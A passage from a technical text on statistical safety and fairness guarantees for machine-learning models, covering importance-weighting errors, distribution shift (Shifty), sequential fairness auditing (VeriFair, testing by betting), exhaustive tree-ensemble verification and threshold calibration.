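The theorem assumes that the recorded histories and the old policy's probabilities are correct, which no proof about the formula can verify. Suppose the log in our one-dose example gives the old policy's probability of a high dose as 10% when it was really 5%. High-dose days then get a weight of 9 instead of 18, and the estimated rate of bad days under the new policy is 9.5% instead of 18.5%. More data with the same logging error would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

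Averaging the weights is a simple check for this error. If the recorded probabilities are right and the policies overlap, the weights average 1 over many histories. Here they would average about 0.56. But the check misses other errors. If a doctor gives high doses mainly on days when the patient feels well, and the log doesn't record how the patient feels, the overall 10% can be correct and the weights will average 1. The estimate will still be wrong, because the high-dose days in the records were unusually safe. The weights also can't reveal errors caused by a patient injecting a different dose from the recommended one, or by a meter storing a false reading.

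Some errors may be deliberate. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) asked how far an attacker could shift the result of a safety test by tampering with the data. They found that existing methods can be extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted data points, because those points can have large weights. Some methods divide the sum of the weighted outcomes by the sum of the weights, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Suppose 1,000 genuine histories have weights that add up to 1,000, and someone inserts one invented history with a perfect outcome and a weight of 59,049. That history has 98% of the total weight, so the new policy looks nearly perfect whatever the outcomes in the genuine histories.

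Limiting the weights reduces the damage. With a cap of 100, the invented history would make up about 9% of the estimate if the other weights still added up to 1,000. Ozisik and Thomas propose a more robust algorithm and demonstrate it on several problems, including a diabetes simulation. Its guarantee needs an upper limit on the number of corrupted histories, which the user has to supply from knowledge of how the data were collected. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of their paper asked them to make clear to casual readers that diabetes treatment would need medical oversight even with such a guarantee.

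## Using a certified model on a new population

A certificate covers only the population that supplied the test data. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of people in group A and 10% of people in group B, and 80% of the population belongs to A. The overall error rate is 0.8 · 2% + 0.2 · 10% = 3.6%. If 1,000 tests produce 36 errors, the t bound is about 4.6%, so the model meets a limit of 5%. The developer then uses the model in a town where the two groups are equal in size. The overall error rate there is 6%, above the limit, although the model and its error rate in each group have not changed.

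A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to certify a model and the data it is later used on. The error probability δ doesn't account for this shift, because δ covers only bad luck in sampling from the original population. More tests from that population would only estimate the 3.6% more precisely.

*Safe and Practical Machine Learning* (Giguere, 2021) extended Seldonian algorithms to handle this problem. Some of the new algorithms allow for changes in the proportions of groups, and Giguere and several co-authors published these in 2022 as Shifty. Others allow for any change up to a stated size.

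### Reweighting the groups

Shifty assumes that only the group proportions change. Within each group, the joint distribution of people's features, outcomes and protected attributes must stay the same.

If the user knows the new proportions, the algorithm can reweight the old test results. For a group t with an old share pₜ and a new share qₜ, the weight is

w(t) = qₜ / pₜ.

In the example, group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and group B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 1,000 tests contain 16 errors among 800 people in A and 20 errors among 200 people in B. The weighted number of errors is 16 · 0.625 + 20 · 2.5 = 60, or 6%, which is the correct rate for the new town. This is the same importance sampling used to predict the effects of a new insulin policy, except that the weights apply to groups instead of actions.

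Constraints on part of the population need one more step. To bound the approval rate for women, the algorithm needs each group's share among women, not among everyone. If half of group A and 80% of group B are women, then B makes up about 62% of the women in a town with equal groups. The general weight is

w(t) = Pr(T′ = t | C′) / Pr(T = t | C),

where T is the group, C is the condition (here, being a woman), and the primes mark the new population. Bayes' rule gives the numerator from the new overall proportions and the share of each group that meets the condition.

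Giguere's proofs treat the old shares as known, which the dissertation lists as a limitation because users often have to estimate them from the data. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same assumption about groups and accounts for errors in the estimated proportions, but its guarantee holds only on average over data sets.

Both of the usual bounds work on the weighted results, which here range from 0 to 2.5.

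| Bound from 1,000 tests, δ = 0.05 | Original population | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Student's t | 4.6% | 7.9% |

Reweighting makes Hoeffding's margin 2.5 times as wide, so restoring the original margin takes about six times as much data. The t margin becomes 1.9 times as wide, and restoring it takes nearly four times as much data.

For a plain error rate, an exact method also works and needs no weights. With δ/2 for each group, the Clopper–Pearson bounds are 3.2% for A and 15.0% for B, so the bound for equal groups is their average, 9.1%, well below Hoeffding's 15.7%. The same two group bounds give valid bounds for every possible mix of A and B at once.

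### When the new proportions are uncertain

Users rarely know the future proportions exactly, so Shifty also accepts a range for each group's share. It computes the bound for the mixes within those ranges and uses the largest. As with the bound on the best tutoring policy, taking the largest doesn't require a union bound.

If group B's share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the worst mix in the example has 60% in B and an error rate of 6.8%. In general, a different mix changes the weights, their range and their scatter, so no simple formula gives the worst mix. Giguere searches for it with a numerical optimiser. If the optimiser stops before it reaches the worst mix, the bound can be too low.

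For constraints written as formulas, the dissertation's method finds the worst case for each base variable separately and then combines the intervals. The result can be wider than necessary, because the worst cases for different parts of the formula may come from different mixes. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to 60% of group A and 40% of group B, with no difference between men and women in either group. If B's share among both men and women lies between 20% and 60%, each sex's positive rate lies between 48% and 56%. The gap between the sexes is zero for every mix, but the intervals allow a gap of 0.08. Under a limit of 0.1, this leaves only 0.02 for sampling error, and more data will not reduce the 0.08. A single search over mixes for the whole formula would avoid the problem.

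### Tests on student records

Giguere tested the algorithms on the classification task from the grade study, with the same five definitions of fairness but mostly tighter limits. The proportions of racial groups could change after training. A group that made up 10% of the original data could make up anywhere from 7% to 37% afterwards. For each trained model, Giguere then searched for the allowed mix of groups that made the model most unfair.

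The ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the constraints on the original population, but their models violated the constraints in more than 5% of trials under the worst mix. Models from the new algorithms stayed within the limits. With 25 trials per setting, even observing no violations is consistent with a true violation rate of 11%. The ordinary algorithms' failure rates overstate the danger of a typical change, since an adversary chose the mix after seeing the model, but this is still the right test for a guarantee meant to hold for every allowed mix.

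The Hoeffding version of the new algorithm never violated a constraint, but only because it never returned a model. The t version returned models consistently once it had enough data. It usually needed more data than the ordinary algorithms, but about the same amount for demographic parity.

The new models were also less accurate. In most of the experiments, the best linear model that was fair under every allowed mix was about five percentage points less accurate than the best one that was fair on the original population. The algorithm's own models were well below that. Giguere suspects that the algorithm had too little data. For predictive equality, the best model for the original population was 0.0126 inside the limit, while the best model under shift was 0.0021 inside it. To certify the second model, the bound must be six times as close to the true value, which takes about 36 times as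 much data. That explanation is plausible, but the separate worst cases for each base variable probably contribute too.

The 2022 paper claimed that Shifty loses no accuracy if it has enough training data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues reran the experiments with the original code in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm the accuracy claim. Because they used the same code, their rerun is only a weak check for programming errors.

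### When people within a group change

Suppose the schools in the new town use a different exam, and the model's error rate for group B there is 20% instead of 10%. With equal groups, the true overall rate is then 11%. Shifty's estimate is still about 6%, because it comes entirely from people in the original population, and the t bound of 7.9% is too low. With more data, the bound would settle near 6% and be below the true rate almost every time. The model could exceed the limit even with no change in the mix, since a 20% error rate in group B gives 5.6% overall at the original 80/20 split.

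A group can also be so broad that its error rate changes when the mix of people in it changes. Suppose half of group B are recent school leavers, with an error rate of 4%, and half are older applicants, with a rate of 16%. If everyone from group B in the new town is an older applicant, the group's error rate rises from 10% to 16%, even though the rate for each age is unchanged. Defining groups by age as well would fix this, but each group would then have fewer test cases and a wider bound.

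For insulin dosing, every new patient may be a change of this kind. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight learning algorithms on simulated patients with three types of diabetes, in three age groups. Policies that met their safety constraints in training frequently broke them on unseen patients. Reweighting one patient's records by meal size or blood sugar can't fix this if the same dose affects another patient differently. The researchers instead added a shield, which uses a learned model to predict the effect of each dose and blocks doses that look unsafe. For strong algorithms, the shield raised the time patients spent in the target range by 13–14%, but it still depends on good predictions for the new patient.

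### Weights for other changes in inputs

Shifty's weights depend only on a person's group. The same idea works for any change in a model's inputs, as long as the outcomes for a given input stay the same, a condition called covariate shift. Each input's weight is then its probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one.

Exact weights give an unbiased estimate here too, but users usually have to estimate them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, gives four reasons a method with estimated weights may fail. The same inputs may now have different outcomes. The new population may contain inputs that never occurred in the old one. The estimated weights may be wrong, and there may be too little data to fit the correction.

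Estimated weights can work very well under controlled conditions. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) studied a model that predicts a robot's movements, with error ranges meant to contain the true result 90% of the time. As the researchers shifted the distribution of inputs, the share of ranges that contained the true result fell from 90.2% to 55.0%. Learned weights raised it by 35.9 percentage points, to about 91%.

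Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the two-group example this is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 reweighted tests are roughly equivalent to 640 tests from the new town. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a high-probability bound for weighted losses, and its proof relies on the same sum of squared weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger samples, and that when the weights are estimated, their errors must also be controlled.

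*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) puts a price on errors in the weights and on changed outcomes. For a loss between 0 and 1, the weighted risk differs from the true new risk by at most

Δ_shift + Δ_w · Δ_s,

before any allowance for sampling error. Here Δ_shift is the change in average loss for the same inputs, Δ_w is the average error in the weights, and Δ_s is half the difference between the highest and lowest risk across inputs.

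Suppose the user of the two-group model expects a 60/40 mix, but the new town is 50/50. The user's weights are 0.75 and 2, while the correct weights are 0.625 and 2.5, so Δ_w = 0.8 · 0.125 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.2. The risks in the two groups differ by 8 points, so Δ_s is 4 points. The product is 0.8 points, which equals the difference between the estimate of 5.2% and the true rate of 6%. If the error rate in group B also rises to 20%, Δ_shift adds another 5 points. A user can often bound the errors in the weights by studying inputs alone, but bounding Δ_shift requires outcomes from the new population or an assumption about them.

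Developers sometimes use weights without claiming a guarantee. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, weights its test cases by how often each app appears in recent use, with upper and lower limits on the weights. The paper doesn't claim that this restores the exact guarantee unless the weighted method's assumptions hold.

### Allowing for any shift up to a given size

If the user can't say what will change, they can still assume a limit on how much changes. The bound must then cover every population within that distance of the original one. Giguere measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(z)/P(z)) over cases z from the new distribution Q, where P is the old one. If the divergence is at most ε and h is the quantity of interest, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, then

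E_Q[h] ≤ E_P[h] + min over c > 0 of (ε + ln E_P[exp(c(h − E_P[h]))]) / c.

The old distribution of h is also unknown, so the algorithm first computes an ordinary high-confidence bound on its mean. It then looks for the worst result over all old distributions that satisfy this bound.

The table applies several assumptions to the two-group model and ignores sampling error. All the assumptions hold in the town with equal groups, where the error rate is 6%.

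| What the user assumes about the new population | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| Half are in group B, with no change within groups | 6.0% |
| At most 60% are in group B, with no change within groups | 6.8% |
| Any mix, with no change within groups | 10.0% |
| No event is more than 2.5 times as likely as before | 9.0% |
| KL divergence is at most 0.223 | 21.5% |
| Total variation distance is at most 0.3 | 33.6% |

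The last three assumptions also allow for changes within groups, but the KL and total variation bounds are much higher as a result.

Few users could judge how large a KL divergence of 0.223 is. Giguere therefore lets them state that no event will become more than γ times as likely, and converts this into a KL limit of ln γ. The conversion is valid but makes the bound looser than necessary. With γ = 1.2, a certified error rate of 4.6% can rise to at most 1.2 · 4.6% = 5.5%, but the KL bound allows about 22%.

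In the dissertation, Giguere tested this method on the student records with γ = 1.2 and three of the fairness definitions. The models from ordinary Seldonian algorithms became unfair under the worst allowed shift, while those from the new algorithms stayed fair. The new models were again less accurate. But in all but one experiment, there was a model that was fair under shift and almost as accurate as the best one without shift. Giguere again suggests that the algorithms needed more data to find such a model.

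The KL conversion is probably a larger cause. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to equal shares of men and women, and the limit on the gap is 0.1. If the algorithm applies the KL limit to each sex separately, the classifier can pass only if that share is below about 0.7% or above 99.3%, even with unlimited data. If the two groups are equal in size, using the limit of 1.2 directly would allow shares up to about 7%.

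Total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so an error rate can rise by at most that much. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses this to bound false alarms on average over calibration data. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) also gives a version that holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data. With c calibration cases, a target failure rate α and a shift of at most ρ, the success rate is at least

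1 − α − ρ − √(ln(2/δ) / (2c)).

For 1,000 cases, α = δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, this is only about 61%.

Such a bound is only as reliable as the limit on the distance. The paper on text screening points out that a small sample of new documents can't establish this limit without further assumptions about their distribution.

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It suits small changes to many inputs, such as those from a slightly different camera, and Giguere names it as a natural next step. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) uses it to audit the worst-case fairness of classifiers. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for learned optimisation methods, but the distance needed to cover sampling error shrinks only as N^(−1/q),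 where N is the number of samples and q can be large. If q is 10, halving that distance takes 1,024 times as much data.

### Populations that keep changing

When a population changes steadily, old data can help predict the next step. Suppose a model's error rate over six quarters is 3.0%, 3.3%, 3.6%, 3.9%, 4.2% and 4.5%, with 1,000 tests in each. Pooling all the tests gives an average of 3.75% and a t bound of about 4.2%, so the model passes a safety test with a 5% limit. A straight line fitted to the quarterly rates predicts 4.8% for the next quarter and 5.1% for the one after. With sampling error included, the upper bound for the next quarter is about 5.7%, so a safety test based on the forecast would return No Solution Found (NSF).

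The forecast assumes that the trend will continue, rather than that nothing will change. It is better when the change is gradual, but it gives no protection against a sudden one, such as a new exam. It also needs more data than pooling, because a small error in the slope causes a larger error the further ahead the forecast goes.

Using a model can change the population it is applied to. A lender that changes its approval rule also changes which borrowers appear in its later records. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) corrects for this feedback by reweighting, and provides a high-probability guarantee if the developer can quantify the shift. A lender can quantify the shift caused by its own decisions, since it knows the old and new rules. It is much harder to quantify how applicants will change their behaviour in response.

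Monitoring can reveal a shift that nobody predicted. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a running statistic that tends to grow when new error cases no longer resemble earlier ones. Growth is a signal to start a separate data set. The warning comes only after some new cases have occurred, so it can limit the harm but not prevent all of it.

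The most direct remedy is to test the model again on people from the new population. This requires no weights and no assumed limit on the distance between the two populations. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) bases its certificate on the assumption that the test data and later data share one distribution, and lists periodic recalibration as one way to handle shift. For an error limit of 5% and δ = 0.05, the exact binomial bound requires at least 59 new cases, even if the model makes no errors on them. If the true error rate is 3.6%, it requires many more. The developer also has to wait until the outcomes of those cases are known.

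## Auditing a finished classifier by repeated sampling

A regulator or customer often has to judge a model that somebody else trained. The auditor can't change the model and may not see its parameters, but can give it inputs and record its decisions. If inputs are easy to obtain, the auditor can keep sampling until the answer is clear. This is useful because the number of tests needed depends on how far the model's error rate is from the limit, and nobody knows that distance in advance. To have an 80% chance of certifying an error rate below 5%, an auditor needs about 250 tests if the true rate is 2%, and more than 11,000 if it is 4.5%.

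The fixed-sample bounds used so far don't allow this. They hold for one look at a sample whose size the auditor chose beforehand.

### Ten looks at an unsafe model

Suppose a model's true error rate is just above the limit, and the auditor tests it with δ = 0.05. The model passes a single test with probability at most 5%. If it fails, the auditor draws a new sample and tests it again, up to ten tests in all. The chance that the model fails all ten tests can be as low as 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that it passes at least one can be as high as 40%. Using fresh data each time doesn't prevent this, because the model can pass by luck on any new sample.

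Adding each new batch to the old ones, instead of replacing them, makes the results of successive looks more alike. A model exactly at the limit then has about a 17% chance of passing at least once in ten looks at equally spaced sample sizes, and this chance keeps growing with more looks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

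### Rerunning an algorithm after No Solution Found

A developer whose Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) will probably collect more data and run it again. UMass warns that each run needs entirely new data for its safety test. This keeps the error probability of each run at δ, but over ten runs at δ = 0.05, the chance of returning an unsafe model can reach 40%.

Dividing δ among the runs fixes this, by the union bound. Ten planned runs can each use 0.005. A developer who doesn't know how many runs there will be can give run j a share of δ/(j(j + 1)) or δ/2ʲ, since either way the shares never add up to more than δ. The table shows how many error-free tests the tenth run needs under each division to certify an error rate of at most 2% with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

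| δ for run j | δ for run 10 | Error-free tests needed in run 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 every time | 0.05 | 149 |
| 0.05/10, for ten runs at most | 0.005 | 263 |
| 0.05/(j(j + 1)), for any number of runs | 0.00045 | 381 |
| 0.05/2ʲ, for any number of runs | 0.00005 | 492 |

Only the first row lacks a guarantee for the series. The developer has to choose the division before the first run. Anyone who relies on the certificate needs to know how many runs came before it, because a certificate from the tenth run looks like one from the first.

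### VeriFair

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) presents VeriFair, a tool that automatically determines when it has enough samples. The user supplies a classifier, a fairness specification, an error probability Δ and a population model, which is a program that generates random people. The specification is a formula built from arithmetic on group rates, inequalities, and the words "and", "or" and "not", much like the formulas users write for RobinHood. VeriFair returns "fair" or "unfair", and the result is correct with probability at least 1 − Δ.

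In the paper's introductory example, a classifier offers a job to anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. The population model draws college ranks from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Experience has a mean of 15 years for men and 10 for women, with a standard deviation of 5. The specification requires women's offer rate to be at least 80% of men's. The true rates are 97.8% for men and 84.5% for women, a ratio of 0.86, so the correct verdict is "fair".

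VeriFair doesn't calculate these rates from the program. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate a random man and a random woman, run the classifier on both, and update the two observed offer rates.
2. Compute a margin of error for each rate.
3. Carry the two intervals through the formula to get an interval for the ratio minus 0.8.
4. Answer "fair" if the whole interval is at or above zero and "unfair" if it is all below zero. Otherwise, return to step 1.

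The margin in step 2 has to remain valid although the data determine when the loop ends. VeriFair gets it from an adaptive concentration inequality. After n samples of a quantity between 0 and 1, the margin is

ε(δ, n) = √( (0.6 · ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9) · ln(24/δ)) / n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed mean is within this margin of the true mean when the procedure stops, whatever the sample size, provided that it is certain to stop eventually. The first term under the root accounts for checking the mean repeatedly as samples accumulate. It grows only from 2.6 at 1,000 samples to 3.0 at a million, so the margin still shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.

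The next table gives the approximate number of men, and the same number of women, needed to settle the job example if the observed rates match the true ones.

| Δ | Hoeffding, size fixed in advance | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,070 | 6,200 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 11,500 | 16,700 |

At Δ = 5%, being able to stop at any time triples the number of samples needed. But an auditor can calculate the Hoeffding sample size only if they already know the ratio is about 0.86. VeriFair needs less than three times as many samples for an error probability of one in ten billion as for one of 5%.

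### Models and run times

Bastani and colleagues compared VeriFair with FairSquare, an earlier tool that uses numerical integration and never gives a wrong answer. The 39 test problems combined three population models with small classifiers: decision trees with up to 44 nodes, support vector machines, and neural networks with one or two hidden units. With Δ = 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair solved every problem within 200 seconds and was faster on 30 of them. FairSquare exceeded the 900-second limit on four. The two tools agreed on every problem where both gave an answer.

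VeriFair was up to 29 times slower on the easiest problems, mostly because it ran slow Python code hundreds of thousands of times. Rewriting the worst case in C++ cut its running time from 120 seconds to 0.4.

A further test of VeriFair used a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs. Two other networks generated the sketches, one trained on drawings from the United States and one on drawings from elsewhere. The classifier and generator had about 16 million parameters. The specification required the detection rate for foreign sketches to be at least 85% of the rate for American ones. VeriFair found the classifier unfair after 14,000 samples and 301 seconds with Δ = 10⁻⁵, and after 28,000 samples and 606 seconds with Δ = 10⁻¹⁰. FairSquare can't handle this network because the computation contains a loop.

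These tiny probabilities cover errors from sampling the population model, not mistakes in that model. If women in the job example had 8 years of experience on average instead of 10, the ratio would be 0.75 and the correct answer would be "unfair". An auditor can avoid this risk by running VeriFair on real people as they arrive, which Bastani and colleagues suggest when there is no population model. But an unfair classifier might then be in use for some time before VeriFair detects it.

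### Models on the threshold

The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the limit. If the two are equal, VeriFair may run forever, because sampling can't determine whether the classifier meets the limit. Bastani and colleagues prove that it otherwise stops with probability one, as long as the formula doesn't divide by zero.

Changing the limit for the dog classifier, whose true ratio is about 0.59, shows the effect. VeriFair took 84 hours to return "unfair" with a limit of 0.60, and it still had no result after 96 hours with a limit of 0.59.

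They consider such near ties unlikely in practice, but that may be too optimistic when a developer has trained a model to meet the same limit, since such training tends to end close to the threshold, as in the grade study. An auditor can set a maximum number of samples and treat an undecided case like NSF. Another option is Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, which distinguishes a rate below one value from a rate above a higher one. The two values must differ, and the test gives no guarantee for models whose rates fall between them.

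### Confidence sequences

The general tool for repeated looks is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that all hold at once. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference from ordinary intervals in the position of the words "for every t". Ordinary intervals satisfy

for every t, Pr(μ is in Cₜ) ≥ 1 − δ,

while a confidence sequence satisfies

Pr(μ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

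The second statement lets an auditor check the interval after every test and stop for any reason, including that the latest interval looks good. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) constructed such intervals for many kinds of data in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. The widths of these intervals shrink to zero as the sample grows.

UMass lists confidence sequences as a possible way to reuse test data after an algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They work if the developer keeps testing the same candidate, but not if the algorithm uses the failed test to choose a new one.

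### Testing by betting

One way to build a test that allows repeated looks is to treat it as a series of bets. Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a model's error rate is below 5%. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each test result against the claim that the rate is 5% or more. One possible wager multiplies the wealth by 1.04 after a correct answer and by 0.24 after an error. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

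0.95 · 1.04 + 0.05 · 0.24 = 1,

so the auditor gains nothing on average. At higher error rates, the auditor loses on average.

The auditor certifies the model if the wealth ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. Suppose the model is unsafe and the auditor stops betting once the wealth reaches 20. The average wealth can't exceed the initial 1, but it would if the wealth reached 20 with probability above 1/20. The chance of ever certifying an unsafe model is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks the wealth. This result is called Ville's inequality.

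With no errors, the wealth passes 20 after 77 tests, whereas the exact binomial bound at a fixed sample size needs 59. Each error cancels the gain from about 36 correct answers. If the true error rate is 1%, the auditor needs a little over 120 tests on average.

A bolder bet, with multipliers of 1/0.95 for a correct result and 0 for an error, also needs only 59 error-free tests, but a single error leaves the auditor with nothing. The auditor may change the bet from one test to the next, as long as they place each bet before seeing its result.

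Wealth also carries over between rounds of testing. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that p-values lose their guarantee when the decision to continue testing depends on earlier results, while e-values, the general name for such betting scores, remain valid when multiplied. If the first round ends after 53 correct answers with a wealth of 8, the second can start from 8 and needs only 24 more correct answers.

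Betting against every possible error rate produces a confidence sequence, which consists of the rates the bets have not yet ruled out. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), on auditing data labels, makes two bets against each candidate value, one that the true value is higher and one that it is lower. It drops the candidate when the wealth from either bet reaches 2/δ.

### Fairness audits by betting

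Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, used this method to look for unfair models. At each step the auditor sees one prediction for a member of each group, Y₀ and Y₁, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁).

The auditor chooses λ from earlier results, and its sign shows which group the auditor expects to get the higher predictions. If the group averages are equal, the wealth does not grow on average. If they differ by d, the expected number of steps before the auditor declares the model unfair is at most roughly proportional to (1/d²) · ln(1/(d²α)), where α is the accepted probability of declaring a fair model unfair.

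In experiments with credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues compared betting with two ways of repeating a standard test on successive batches. Repeating the test at the same α flagged fair models as unfair far too often, and did so more than half the time in the few cases where it was faster than betting. Dividing α by 2ʲ for batch j controlled these false alarms while conditions stayed the same, but it usually took longer than betting to detect an unfair model.

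These audits protect the developer against a false accusation, but they don't certify fairness, because a model can avoid an accusation simply by having had few tests. To certify fairness, the auditor has to bet against the claim that the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. The multipliers are 1 + λ(ε − (Y₀ − Y₁)) for one direction and 1 + λ(ε + (Y₀ − Y₁)) for the other, with λ positive and small enough to keep the wealth nonnegative. The auditor can certify the model once both wealths have each reached 1/δ. As with the two-sided test on grades, the auditor doesn't need to split δ between the directions.

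When there are many groups, an auditor can merge the bets to raise an alarm sooner. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares three rules. The standard rule for k groups waits until one group's wealth reaches k/α, which is 200 for ten groups and α = 0.05. If every group has a wealth of 1.5, none is near 200, but their product is about 58, above the threshold of 20 for a product of independent bets. If only one group has a problem, averaging the wealths works better, since losses in the other groups can wipe out the product. Merging helps to show that at least one group has a problem, but a certificate for all the groups still requires the bet for each one to succeed.

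### How many samples early stopping saves

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports audits of neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The auditor saw only the predictions and tolerated a gap of up to 0.05 between men and women. The sequential audit stopped when the data favoured one verdict strongly enough, or ended without a verdict if it reached 4,000 queries or ran out of people. Each row of the table covers two networks, with 20 audits of each.

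| Data and criterion | True gap | Average queries | Audits with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.17 | 191–215 | 0% |
| California census, demographic parity | 0.09 | 2,349–2,412 | 25–30% |
| California census, equal opportunity | 0.01–0.02 | 1,257–2,711 | 0–30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.08 | 2,492–2,751 | 70–80% |

The fixed-size audit used 4,000 queries, or 3,362 in the last row, and was right at least 95% of the time for every network. In the first row, the sequential audit therefore used about 95% fewer queries, but this comparison overstates its advantage. If a third of the people are women and a network predicts a high income for 25% of men and 8% of women, a fixed-size test planned for this gap would need only about 220 queries to detect the violation 80% of the time. The main benefit of early stopping is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the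 gap beforehand.

The procedure also has no exact error guarantee. Pitsiorlas and colleagues took its stopping thresholds from Wald's test, whose proof doesn't cover this use. None of the audits accepted an unfair model, but 10% of the audits of one fair network wrongly rejected it.

Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor choose which groups to examine as results come in, and their auditor sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations. So few can be enough when failures are obvious. Suppose a system should succeed at least 90% of the time in every group, and the auditor bets that the rate in one group is 50%. Each failure then multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so two failures in a row are enough to raise it past 20.

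Passing such an audit is harder to interpret, because it shows only that this auditor's strategy didn't find a failing group. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass means every sufficiently large group is acceptable only under two conditions. The strategy must be one that would eventually find a failing group if one exists, and the testing budget must grow without limit.

### Checking every input

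For some small models, an auditor can avoid sampling. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) presents BoxQTE, a method for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. The trees divide the possible inputs into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same prediction. BoxQTE looks for pairs of boxes with different predictions that a person could move between by changing only a sensitive attribute such as age or gender. It can also allow small changes in the other attributes. A logic solver finds these pairs and proves when none are left, and the program adds up the volume of the affected regions.

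Zhao and colleagues tested it on models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five data sets. It finished all 25 problems in an average of 131 seconds. In a bank marketing model, changing the client's age could alter the prediction for 8.2% of the input space. In the Adult income model, changing gender alone never altered a prediction.

Sampling can't prove that a classifier never violates a constraint. Even if a million random inputs contain no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about three in a million. Rare violations are also easy to miss. In a credit model, changing age affected the output for only 0.04% of inputs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have a 67% chance of missing them all. The best of four existing testing tools found 1,930 such inputs in an hour, while BoxQTE mapped all the affected regions in 27 seconds and could then generate almost a million examples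 in five more seconds.

An auditor can also stop BoxQTE early without correcting for repeated looks. At any point, BoxQTE has a lower and an upper bound on the affected share, and both are certain because they come from regions it has checked completely.

The affected share is a share of possible inputs, not of people. A box of implausible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 40 years of work experience, counts as much as an equally large box that describes thousands of real clients. The 8.2% in the bank model could therefore correspond to far more or far fewer than 8.2% of the bank's clients. Group criteria such as demographic parity depend on how common each kind of person is, so an exhaustive method needs a population model, like the one FairSquare uses, to check them.

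The computation also grows steeply with the size of the model. Fifty trees with eight leaves each have 8⁵⁰ possible combinations of leaves. Most of these match no input, but Zhao and colleagues expect the number of non-empty boxes to grow exponentially too. Similar methods for neural networks, such as DeepGemini and FairQuant, repeatedly split the input space into smaller regions. When Zhao and colleagues adapted this approach to their tree models, the best version finished only 9 of the 25 problems within ten minutes. BoxQTE also requires access to the trees themselves, which an outside auditor may never see, whereas VeriFair requires only the model's decisions.

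## Setting the thresholds of a trained model

An auditor can only reject a model that exceeds its limit, but the developer can often do something milder, such as setting a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. This changes a single number and leaves the trained weights unchanged.

Let λ denote such a setting, with higher values stricter. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss at that setting, and the user wants it to be at most α. In the notation used so far, the constraint function is g = R(λ) − α.

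### One test per threshold

Suppose a model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the developer considers 100 thresholds, from 0.99 down to 0.00. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. The limit α allows wrong answers on at most 5% of all questions, and δ is 0.05. The developer has 1,000 calibration questions, which have known answers and were not used in training.

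*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each setting separately against the null hypothesis that its risk is above α. The p-value is a bound on the probability of seeing losses as low as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. When α is a 5% rate of wrong answers, the p-value is the chance of getting no more than the observed number of wrong answers if the true rate were 5%. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is acceptable.

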